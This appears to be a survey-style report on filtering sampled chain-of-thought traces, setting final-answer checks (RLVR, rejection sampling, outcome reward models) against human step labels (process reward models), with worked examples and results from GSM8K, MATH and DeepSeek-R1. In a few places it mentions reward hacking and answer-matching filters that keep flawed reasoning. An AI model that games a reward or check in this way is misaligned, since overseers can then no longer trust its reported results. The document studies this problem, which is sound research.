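# Filtering sampled chain-of-thought traces by human step checks or by final-answer checks

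## What it means to sample reasoning and filter it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out its reasoning on a problem before it states an answer. Researchers sample this reasoning in bulk, discard the samples they judge to be bad, and use the rest to train models or to choose an answer. They disagree about how to filter the samples. A program can compare the final answer with a known one and ignore the reasoning, or people can read the reasoning and judge each step. Researchers can also use formal proof or have other models judge the samples. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from mathematics, where final answers are easy to check.

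### Language models and traces

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce new text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of building such a model, engineers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text.

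A model that has gone through only this stage is called a pretrained model, or base model. It continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

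Because each draw is random, the same question can yield different texts. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often.

A trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning text a model writes up to and including its final answer. A short prompt can be enough to elicit one, such as "Let's think step by step", which Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested. The model that writes the traces is called the generator. Traces usually fall into steps, often one per line. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count the final answer as the last step and caution that the written steps need not match the computation inside the network. A filter checks only the written text, so passing it does not establish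 how the model reached its answer.

### What the traces are for

One use of filtered traces is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In rejection sampling, researchers sample many traces, keep the good ones and train the model to write more like them. Uesato and colleagues did this repeatedly. They sampled 96 traces per problem, kept those whose final answer was right, fine-tuned on them, and started again with the updated model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did a single round to get their generator to put one step on each line. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used rejection sampling to help build a set of about 800,000 samples for its R1 model, some of them on tasks other than reasoning.

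Traces are also used to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a score instead of prose. This training needs both good and bad traces, so the rejected ones stay in the data as examples that should score low. The filter's results serve as the labels.

A trained reward model can then select an answer at test time, when the correct answer is unknown. In best-of-N, the generator writes N traces for a problem and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The usual alternative is majority voting, which needs no reward model and takes the most common final answer. When Lightman and colleagues evaluate best-of-N, they grade the selected trace by its final answer alone, so a trace with a right answer and a bad step still counts as a success.

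Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is similar to the fine-tuning loop. The model writes traces, a mechanical check gives a reward when it accepts the final answer, and the training algorithm makes rewarded traces more likely. Rejected traces also affect training. The algorithm that DeepSeek used compares each trace's reward with the average for its question and makes below-average traces less likely.

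### Two filters and two reward models

Suppose a trace has steps s₁ to s_K and final answer a, and the answer key lists a\*. A final-answer filter keeps the trace if a mechanical check accepts a as equal to a\*, regardless of the steps. A step filter keeps the trace only if a judge marks every step correct.

Checking final answers takes almost no work once an answer key exists, but checking steps requires someone to read them. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate this and hired people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral meaning ambiguous or subtly misleading. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators only to find the first major mistake, if there was one. They defined a major mistake as a step that expresses something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the first major mistake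 get the label "correct", and that step and all later ones get "incorrect".

Each filter has a reward model to match. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole trace ends in a correct answer. The recipe comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*: sample 100 solutions to each training problem, label each one by its final answer, and train a model to predict the label. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict whether each step is correct. To rank whole traces with a PRM, someone has to turn many step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the model's estimate that every step is right:

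score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

If four steps score 0.95 each, the product of their scores is about 0.81. If one score drops to 0.2, the product falls to about 0.17, so a single doubtful step can get a trace rejected.

A filter can accept a trace that reaches the right answer through wrong or missing reasoning (a false positive) or reject a sound trace (a false negative). Work on answer checkers often uses "false positive" only when a checker accepts a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checker errors, attribute the difference to what the designer wants to reward. A trace that reaches the right answer by luck is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, but not an error if the aim is correct answers. The trace error rate, a measure from Uesato and colleagues, is the share of correct-answer traces that contain at least one wrong step.

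### Loose and strict formal verification

People use the phrase "formal verification of the final answer" in two senses that have little in common.

Loosely, a final-answer check is any mechanical check of a model's answer. The simplest is a match against an answer key. Uesato and colleagues could compare answers character by character because every answer in their problem set is a whole number. A less strict check compares expressions symbolically, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. For programming problems, the check runs the model's code on a set of tests. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, divides the typical mathematics checker into three operations: extracting part of the response, normalising it, and comparing it with the reference under some notion of equivalence. Because people write the rules for each operation, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*,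 call such programs rule-based verifiers.

In the strict sense, formal verification means proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) defines it for software as mathematically proving that a program meets a precise specification. In mathematics, it means proving a statement in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks every inference against fixed rules. Strictly speaking, then, "formal verification of the final answer" is an odd phrase, because one can prove a statement but not a number such as 36. To prove that a certain group pays 36 dollars, someone must first write the problem as a formal statement. The proof assistant then checks every step of the argument, which a loose check does not do.

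Most published work on filtering and training uses "verified" in the loose sense, meaning that the answer matched or the tests passed. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term RLVR, describes the method as replacing the reward model with a "verification function". *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the loose sense from the formal one. Its standard RLVR setting compares an output with a known answer or a test suite, and it groups acceptance by a formal checker with rewards that come from an environment. Unless a paper names a proof assistant, it is safest to assume the loose sense.

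### One problem, four traces

Four people buy tickets at $12 each and get 25% off. How much do they pay in total? The full price is 4 × 12 = 48 dollars and the discount is a quarter of that, 12 dollars, so they pay 48 − 12 = 36 dollars. Suppose a generator writes four traces for this problem, and the answer key lists "36".

Trace A goes exactly as above. Trace B gets to 48, then subtracts 12 "because a ticket costs 12", and arrives at 36. Trace C is the same as A until the last line, where it has 48 − 12 = 38. Trace D is sound all the way but gives its result as "thirty-six dollars", and the checker recognises only numerals. If the step judge makes no mistakes, the filters sort them like this:

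| Trace | Final answer | Final-answer filter | Step filter | Step labels, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | keeps | keeps | right, right, right |
| B | 36 | keeps (false positive) | rejects | right, wrong |
| C | 38 | rejects | rejects | right, right, wrong |
| D | thirty-six dollars | rejects (false negative) | keeps | right, right, right |

The trace error rate for this batch is one in three, or one in two if the checker decides which answers count as correct.

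B is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. A generous labeller might take the second line for a shortcut, because a quarter off four equal tickets is the price of one ticket. But that reason never appears in the trace, and the one that does fails when the numbers change. With five people, the full price is 60 and the right answer is 45, but subtracting one ticket leaves 48. Errors in real traces can be more obvious. Uesato and colleagues print a trace for a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every 2 days if he uses 6 a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

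Real checkers fail on smaller differences than the one in D, which may look contrived because a model that has just written 48 − 12 would normally write 36. Xin found checkers that accept an expression but reject the same expression with a period after it. Huang and colleagues point out that a checker can also reject an answer over its units, such as "180 minutes" when the key is "3 hours".

Both filters throw C away, so for building a fine-tuning set they come to the same thing. They differ in what a reward model can learn from it. The final-answer label on C amounts to "incorrect", and the mistake could be anywhere. The step labels put it in the third line and clear the first two. Lightman and colleagues describe the general case this way: for a correct solution both kinds of label carry the same information, and for an incorrect one the step labels add the location of the mistake. (Their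 "correct" means correct throughout, so B falls outside the comparison.)

The difference matters because ORM training usually copies the one outcome label onto every token of the trace, as Lambert explains. The same line, 4 × 12 = 48, therefore counts as correct in A and incorrect in C, and B's bad subtraction counts as correct. Some of these errors may average out over thousands of traces, since good lines should appear more often in traces that reach the right answer. A PRM gets the right target for each line from the start, but someone has to read each line to provide it.

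### From 2021 to 2025

For this report, the line of work begins in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They used it to train the reward models described above, which they called verifiers. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning and so enter the training data with the wrong label.

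In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind directly compared answer labels with step labels on GSM8K, training their process reward model (PRM) on human annotations of 1,560 sampled traces. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on the harder MATH problems with far more human labour. They collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and published them as PRM800K. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts the uses of PRMs into ranking or guiding samples at test time and supplying rewards during training.

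The field then returned to checking final answers. *Tulu 3* had given RLVR its name in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 made it popular in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward for R1-Zero, the first version of the model. For mathematics, the model has to put its answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a rule checks it. For programming, the code has to pass a set of test cases. A further reward covers format, mainly that the reasoning sits between the right tags, and no part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek said it used neither an ORM nor a PRM for these tasks because learned reward models are open to reward hacking, in which training finds outputs that score well without being good, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi wrote that RLVR underpins most open reasoning models.

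## How traces are drawn from a pretrained model

Getting a trace from a language model requires a prompt that the model will continue with reasoning. In 2022 such prompts needed careful design, because models tended to follow a maths question with just an answer, usually a wrong one. One solution was to end the prompt with the first few words of the reasoning.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, prompted the model twice for each problem. The first prompt has the form "Q: [problem]. A: Let's think step by step." In ordinary text, steps usually follow a line like that. The second prompt consists of the first prompt, the reasoning the model has just written, and the start of a sentence that the model completes with its answer. For arithmetic, the sentence starts with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is",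 and for multiple choice, it starts with "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is".

A parser then takes the first part of the completion that fits the expected format. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", its answer counts as 375. On multiple-choice questions, the parser takes the first capital letter. This crude rule can credit a model with a choice it didn't make. In one printed example, the question is what is necessary for getting in shape, and the model answers "B, C, and D". The parser takes B, which matches the key, so the answer is scored as correct.

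The main results come from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% without the phrase to 78.7% with it. On GSM8K it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on a task of joining the last letters of four names, from 0.2% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little on two easier arithmetic sets (74.6% to 78.0% and 72.2% to 69.6%), possibly because their problems have no intermediate steps to write out.

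OpenAI had already fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so it was not strictly a pretrained model. But the effect was about as large on Google's PaLM 540B, which had no such tuning. Its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The phrase did little on much smaller models.

It also failed to help with commonsense questions. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score was 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it when Kojima and colleagues ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is". Their other StrategyQA result, a rise from 12.7% to 54.8%, had a low baseline because of the wording of the answer prompt. Some of the reasoning on commonsense questions was sensible even where the answer was wrong. Asked where one would find a well-used toy car, the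 model reasoned that toy cars are in children's rooms and children's rooms are in houses, and chose "house" when the correct answer was "child's room".

The choice of trigger prompt mattered a good deal. These are some of the sixteen that Kojima and colleagues tried on MultiArith with text-davinci-002:

| Trigger prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
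| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |
| (no trigger) | 17.7% |

The single word "First" works almost as well as the famous wording. The phrases that help are ones that a worked solution would naturally follow. Irrelevant phrases left accuracy at or slightly below the baseline, so the gain does not come simply from adding text to the prompt.

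### Worked examples

A few months earlier, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had obtained traces by putting eight solved problems before the new one in the prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution calculates that the cans hold 6 balls, adds 5 and 6, and ends with "The answer is 11." The model then writes its own solution in the same style. This normally ends with the same phrase, so a parser can find the answer without a second prompt.

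Worked examples give higher accuracy than the trigger prompt. With text-davinci-002, Kojima and colleagues measured accuracy of 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K using eight worked examples, against 78.7% and 40.7% using the trigger prompt alone. With eight examples that gave only questions and answers, accuracy was 33.8% and 15.6%, so the gain comes from the reasoning in the examples. However, someone has to write examples that suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put commonsense examples in front of MultiArith problems, accuracy was only 27.0%.

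Wei and colleagues also looked into why written reasoning helps. To test whether the extra computation from a longer output explains the gain, they had the model write a row of dots before its answer. That did no better than answering directly. Putting the reasoning after the answer did no better either, which suggests that the model needs the steps in its context when it writes the answer. Writing only an equation was enough for problems of one or two steps but helped little on GSM8K.

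### Sampling many traces, and which problems they come from

Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so rerunning a prompt gives the same trace. To collect many different traces per problem, researchers sample tokens at random, at a temperature T above zero. The network gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the program picks that token with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Raising the temperature therefore produces fewer near-copies of the same solution but more nonsense. The studies below often use temperatures around 0.6.

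Let p be the probability that a single trace for a given problem ends in an answer the checker accepts. K independent traces all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one correct trace is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With K = 64 traces per problem, each succeeding with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^64. This is about 96% when p = 0.05 but only about 6% when p = 0.001. Raising the chance to 96% for the harder problem would take about 3,300 traces.

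The kept set leans towards easy problems because they yield more correct traces. Suppose a pool has 100 problems at p = 0.9, 100 at p = 0.05 and 100 at p = 0.001, where p is the chance that a trace is correct, and 64 traces are sampled for each problem. A filter that keeps every correct trace collects about 5,760 from the easy problems, 320 from the middle group and 6 from the hard ones, so the easy third of the pool supplies about 95% of the data. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) builds a rejection-sampling set this way, with every correct trace as its own training example. Keeping at most one trace per problem would reduce the counts to roughly 100, 96 and 6, but the other 94 or so hard problems would still be missing because they have no correct trace.

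In the formula, p is the success rate on a single problem, not on a whole benchmark. A model that scores 5% on a benchmark might have p = 0.05 on every problem, or p = 1 on a twentieth of them and 0 on the rest, in which case drawing more samples would not solve any more problems. The rate also includes correct answers reached by luck. Blind guessing on a five-option question gives p = 0.2, so 64 traces will almost certainly include one that a final-answer filter accepts.

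### Models that reason without a trigger

Newer models write out their reasoning without being asked, so much of this prompting is no longer needed. The most direct recent test is *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, November 2026), which ran 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters and counted any answer over 16 tokens as long. With no instruction about showing work, the models gave long answers to essentially every GSM8K question. They still did so 43% of the time when asked for the final answer without any working, and a third of the time when told not to show working "under any circumstances". Under the milder of these two prompts, about two-thirds of the long replies to maths questions contained a real reasoning step, and most of the others just added text such as a restatement of the question.

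How much "think step by step" still helps therefore depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues compared it with asking for the answer alone and with forcing an answer, which they did by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship that they ran with its reasoning mode off, step-by-step prompting added 2.7 points on competition maths over the requested answers and 16.0 over the forced ones. So written reasoning still helps this model a lot, but telling it to reason hardly matters, because it mostly reasons even when asked for the answer alone. Kojima and colleagues' 2022 baseline was closer to the forced one, since their prompt led straight into the answer. That is one reason not to compare their 61-point gain on MultiArith directly with a modern gain of two or three points.

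The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. Rewording the request had a smaller effect, reversing 13% of pairs on GSM8K.

According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models from three leading developers reason by default, and users can no longer turn this off. A trigger prompt may even hurt their performance. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, mentions a drop on cognitive psychology tasks when people used chain-of-thought prompts with reasoning models. This is weak evidence because the guide reports the result secondhand.

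In models like these, a template replaces the trigger. The template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks a problem through and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. It contains no worked examples or advice on how to reason. Other models have an explicit switch. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* that Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B needed the system instruction "detailed thinking on" to write a separate block of reasoning.

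### Whether the base model could have written the trace anyway

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes correct traces more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether it also produces reasoning that the base model could not. If it doesn't, drawing enough samples from the base model would yield the same traces.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It is the yield formula averaged over a benchmark. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as k grew the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests on code and visual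 problems showed the same pattern, although most of the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach correct answers by guessing. To check, Yue and colleagues read the traces for GSM8K problems that the model solved at least once but in less than 5% of attempts. Of these 25 problems, 24 had at least one sound trace. A similar check on AIME, a harder competition, covered only a handful of problems, and 5 of the 6 clear cases had a sound trace. Lucky guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the result, at least on easy maths.

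Two other findings support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding before training and got right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses no further training. Its algorithm samples from a base model, favouring traces to which the model already assigns high probability. On single attempts, it roughly matches a model trained with reinforcement learning.

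*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling average can hide real gains. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total still fell. I would not rely on the newly solvable problems alone as evidence of gains, since a base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time, and the problem could later look newly solvable by chance.

 

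When they trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, a result that is harder to explain away.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest counterexample, though from outside ordinary maths. It uses a family of puzzles on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct never fully succeeded in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved the whole family. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so this does not quite test a base model, but sampling from it would have yielded no fully successful traces to keep.

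*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a theorem that supports the sceptics. It treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies, each with a fixed success rate on each problem, and training as a shift of probability among them. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, every gain in single-attempt accuracy makes some problem less likely to be solved. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies that do worse than average overall, the base model must outperform the trained one at large k. The proof explains how the crossover can arise, but it can't show that training never adds anything, because the strategies and their success rates are fixed from the start.

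Training may change exactly those success rates. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RLVR makes single steps more reliable, so long chains of steps can succeed. A chain of 20 steps succeeds 12% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, and 82% of the time if each works 99% of the time. On this view, the two camps are partly arguing about how small p, the chance that a sampled trace is correct, can get before it no longer makes sense to say the base model can solve the problem. A few hundred samples often include a correct trace for school maths and much competition maths, but include none for some unfamiliar puzzles.

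### Showing the generator the answer

When every sample fails, one shortcut is to show the generator the correct answer and ask for a trace that reaches it. The best-known version is STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, which does this for the problems the model could not solve and fine-tunes on the results. Passing a final-answer filter is not evidence that these traces are soundly reasoned, because the generator was given the answer.

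In July 2026, Lee and colleagues tested the shortcut of showing the model the answer. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same maths problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They checked the final answers in both sets with the same filter and kept the 935 problems that had a correct trace in each. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, with the same recipe, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

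On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the copy of Qwen3-8B trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1% and the copy trained on answer-shown traces scored 78.9%. On 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. The gap was smaller on GSM8K (95.4% against 90.5%) and absent on the easiest level of MATH-500. Qwen3-8B had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so its own ordinary traces didn't improve its score, and almost all of the gap on that benchmark came from the answer-shown traces making the model worse.

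The answer-shown traces were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To rule out length as the cause, Lee and colleagues cut each ordinary trace to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained again. The result was 95.0%.

The next experiment kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction. Asking the model to derive the solution first and state the answer at the end raised the score from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm therefore comes from telling the model to work towards the answer, rather than from letting it see the answer. The remaining harm may be slightly larger than it appears here, because the runs with neutral instructions used a different memory setting in training, and an ordinary-trace run with that setting scored 96.2%.

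Training on answer-shown traces may work less well because they often state the answer early. In 47% of them, the correct answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of ordinary traces. Lee and colleagues trained separately on the 438 answer-shown traces that stated the answer early and on the 497 others. Training on the early group gave a score of 64.2%, and training on the rest gave 86.2%. Ordinary traces for the same two groups of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%. Deleting only the line that first stated the answer from the early traces raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%. On new problems, where it had no answer to copy, the trained model also stated its answer early, and it more often ran out of space before finishing.

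This design differs from how people use the shortcut. All 935 problems were ones the model could solve unaided, whereas STaR shows the answer only for problems the model could not solve. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which answer-shown traces filled in for failures and made up 46% of the training set. Adding these traces lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 95.2% with ordinary traces alone to 91.2%. This 4.0-point loss is much smaller than the earlier 16.2 points. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the loss was 1.5 points.

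The harm varies widely between models, from 1.2 points for one DeepSeek model to 29.8 for Qwen3-1.7B in the main comparison. The harm also appeared in code, where traces written with access to the reference solution lowered the pass rate on one benchmark from 68.3% to 58.8%, even though all the training programs had passed their tests. Two multiple-choice benchmarks showed no clear difference.

In question answering, the shortcut can even help. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions from supplied passages. On the benchmark that supplied the training questions, training on STaR-style traces gave 51.0% exact matches, against 42.6% for training on the model's own correct traces. The STaR-style traces also did better on two of three other benchmarks. The study compared whole training recipes, whereas Lee and colleagues ran a controlled test.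 A trace that points to the right passage may still be useful however the model produced it, whereas a maths trace has to show how to find an answer that the problem doesn't supply.

Korman still provides the answer but drops the instruction to justify it. A second model learns from the generator's successful traces to write similar reasoning when given the problem and the answer. The generator then trains on the second model's traces that lead the generator to the right answer, mixed in some runs with its ordinary correct traces. On hard problems in Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, success on a single attempt rose from 8% to 19%. Gains on GSM8K were smaller. A Countdown answer is a whole expression, which reveals much more of the solution than a single number does. Korman tested only a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether larger models would avoid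 the harm that Lee and colleagues found.

Another approach keeps the answer hidden and changes the problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task that the model never solved, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. Denser rewards, incentives for diversity and finer credit assignment all failed to get learning started. When they added easier versions of the task to the training set, the model learned to solve the hard one.

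## The case for checking only the final answer

The main argument for a final-answer filter is that it costs less than human review. A program can apply it to millions of traces, and nobody has to read or even be able to follow them. Supporters expect this advantage to grow because, as Yang and colleagues point out, human review gets more expensive as traces get longer, and on very hard problems even experts may need a model's help to find the errors.

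Supporters also argue that a final-answer filter leaves a model free to find its own methods. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human-written solutions because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a trace in which the model stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait", and starts re-checking its work. A final-answer filter keeps traces in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, which a strict step filter would reject, so the model can learn to correct itself.

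The remaining argument concerns reward hacking. A rule that compares 36 with 36 offers much less to exploit than a learned judge does.

### Rejection sampling, from STaR to RLVR

The basic training loop takes a set of problems with known answers and a model that can solve some of them:

1. Sample K traces for each problem.
2. Extract the final answer from each trace.
3. Keep the traces whose answer matches the key.
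4. Remove duplicates.
5. Fine-tune a model on the traces that remain.
6. Repeat from step 1 with the new model.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of final-answer filtering on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using about ten worked examples. They used greedy decoding to generate one trace per problem (K = 1). When the model got a problem wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked again. In each round, they fine-tuned from the original model to avoid overfitting. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without reasoning and 73.0% for a version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger. Without the traces generated after showing the model the answer, accuracy was 68.8%.

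On GSM8K the loop reached only 10.7%, up from 3.1% with worked examples alone. The final model had trained on less than 29% of the problems, because the loop never reached the right answer on the others. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures, the models got worse because more traces reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Later researchers have sampled at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0 with good results, possibly because stronger generators reach fewer right answers by chance.

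Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 traces per GSM8K problem and did a single round of filtering and fine-tuning, which they called rejection sampling fine-tuning. They dropped traces with a wrong final answer or an arithmetic error, which a Python program can find, so their filter did check the arithmetic in the steps. They kept one trace for each distinct list of equations to remove duplicates.

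LLaMA-7B produced an average of 53.3 correct traces per problem, but only 5.25 were distinct. Training it on the distinct traces and the original human solutions raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced more correct traces (88.7 per problem) but fewer distinct ones (2.78), and its accuracy did not improve. Training LLaMA-7B on traces pooled from several models brought its accuracy to 49.3%. Variety therefore seems to matter more than the number of correct traces. Training on all the traces, including duplicates, gave similar accuracy but took much longer.

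In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran several rounds of a method they called ReST-EM with PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and introductory programming problems. Training on the models' own filtered solutions gave larger gains than training on human-written ones, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. They left out traces produced by showing the model the correct answer because, in preliminary tests, these greatly increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning.

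ReST-EM also shows how close filtering is to reinforcement learning. Let r(x, y) be 1 if the check accepts trace y for problem x, and 0 if it rejects it. Each round adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the average, over the sampled traces, of

r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x)

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes that trace. Rejected traces contribute zero, so this amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted ones. Reinforcement learning instead tries to raise the expected reward, which here is the chance that a new trace passes. The gradient of that chance is the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log p_θ(y | x) over traces from the current model, and differentiating the expression above gives the same thing. The methods differ in timing. ReST-EM collects a whole dataset from one fixed model before training, whereas reinforcement learning draws new traces after each small update.

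DeepSeek's algorithm for RLVR, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also makes use of rejected traces. Within the group of traces for one question, it gives trace i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 traces pass, each passing trace gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

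### Training an outcome reward model

Final-answer labels can also train an outcome reward model (ORM). Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a generator for two passes over the training problems, because more passes made its solutions less varied. They then trained the ORM for one pass on the generator's labelled solutions.

Every token in a trace is labeled by whether the final answer is correct, so the same opening lines can have a target of 1 in one trace and 0 in another. The best prediction after those lines is the share of traces with that opening that reach a correct answer. With enough traces, the model's score should stay high after a sound line and fall after a mistake from which the generator rarely recovers. Answer labels can therefore teach a model something about where traces go wrong, even though they don't show where the mistakes are.

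Cobbe and colleagues compared an ORM that predicts at every token with one that predicts only at the end of the solution. The first learned more slowly but performed better in the end, while the second soon began to overfit. They suggest that predicting throughout pushes the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answers.

Still, an ORM is a learned model and can give wrong solutions high scores. When Cobbe and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter ORM to choose among increasing numbers of candidates, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then fell. They think a larger search finds more wrong solutions that score well. They also found that a small ORM worked well with a large generator, which suggests that the ORM relied partly on coarse cues. Both findings are reasons to use the mechanical check directly wherever an answer key exists.

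### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1-Zero is the purest large test of checking only the final answer. DeepSeek used GRPO to train a base model on questions that a program could check: 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems, and a set of programming tasks. The accuracy and format rewards had equal weight. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

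Each training step used 16 traces for each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. This produced about 5.3 million traces, roughly 70 times the number of solutions that people labelled for PRM800K. On the 2024 AIME, single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

However, R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek therefore added several stages:

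- **A readable start.** DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero for a few thousand prompts and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. It used the algebra program SymPy to compare mathematical answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote the traces in a more natural style, and the base model trained on the results.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The rewards were the same as before, plus one for staying in a single language.
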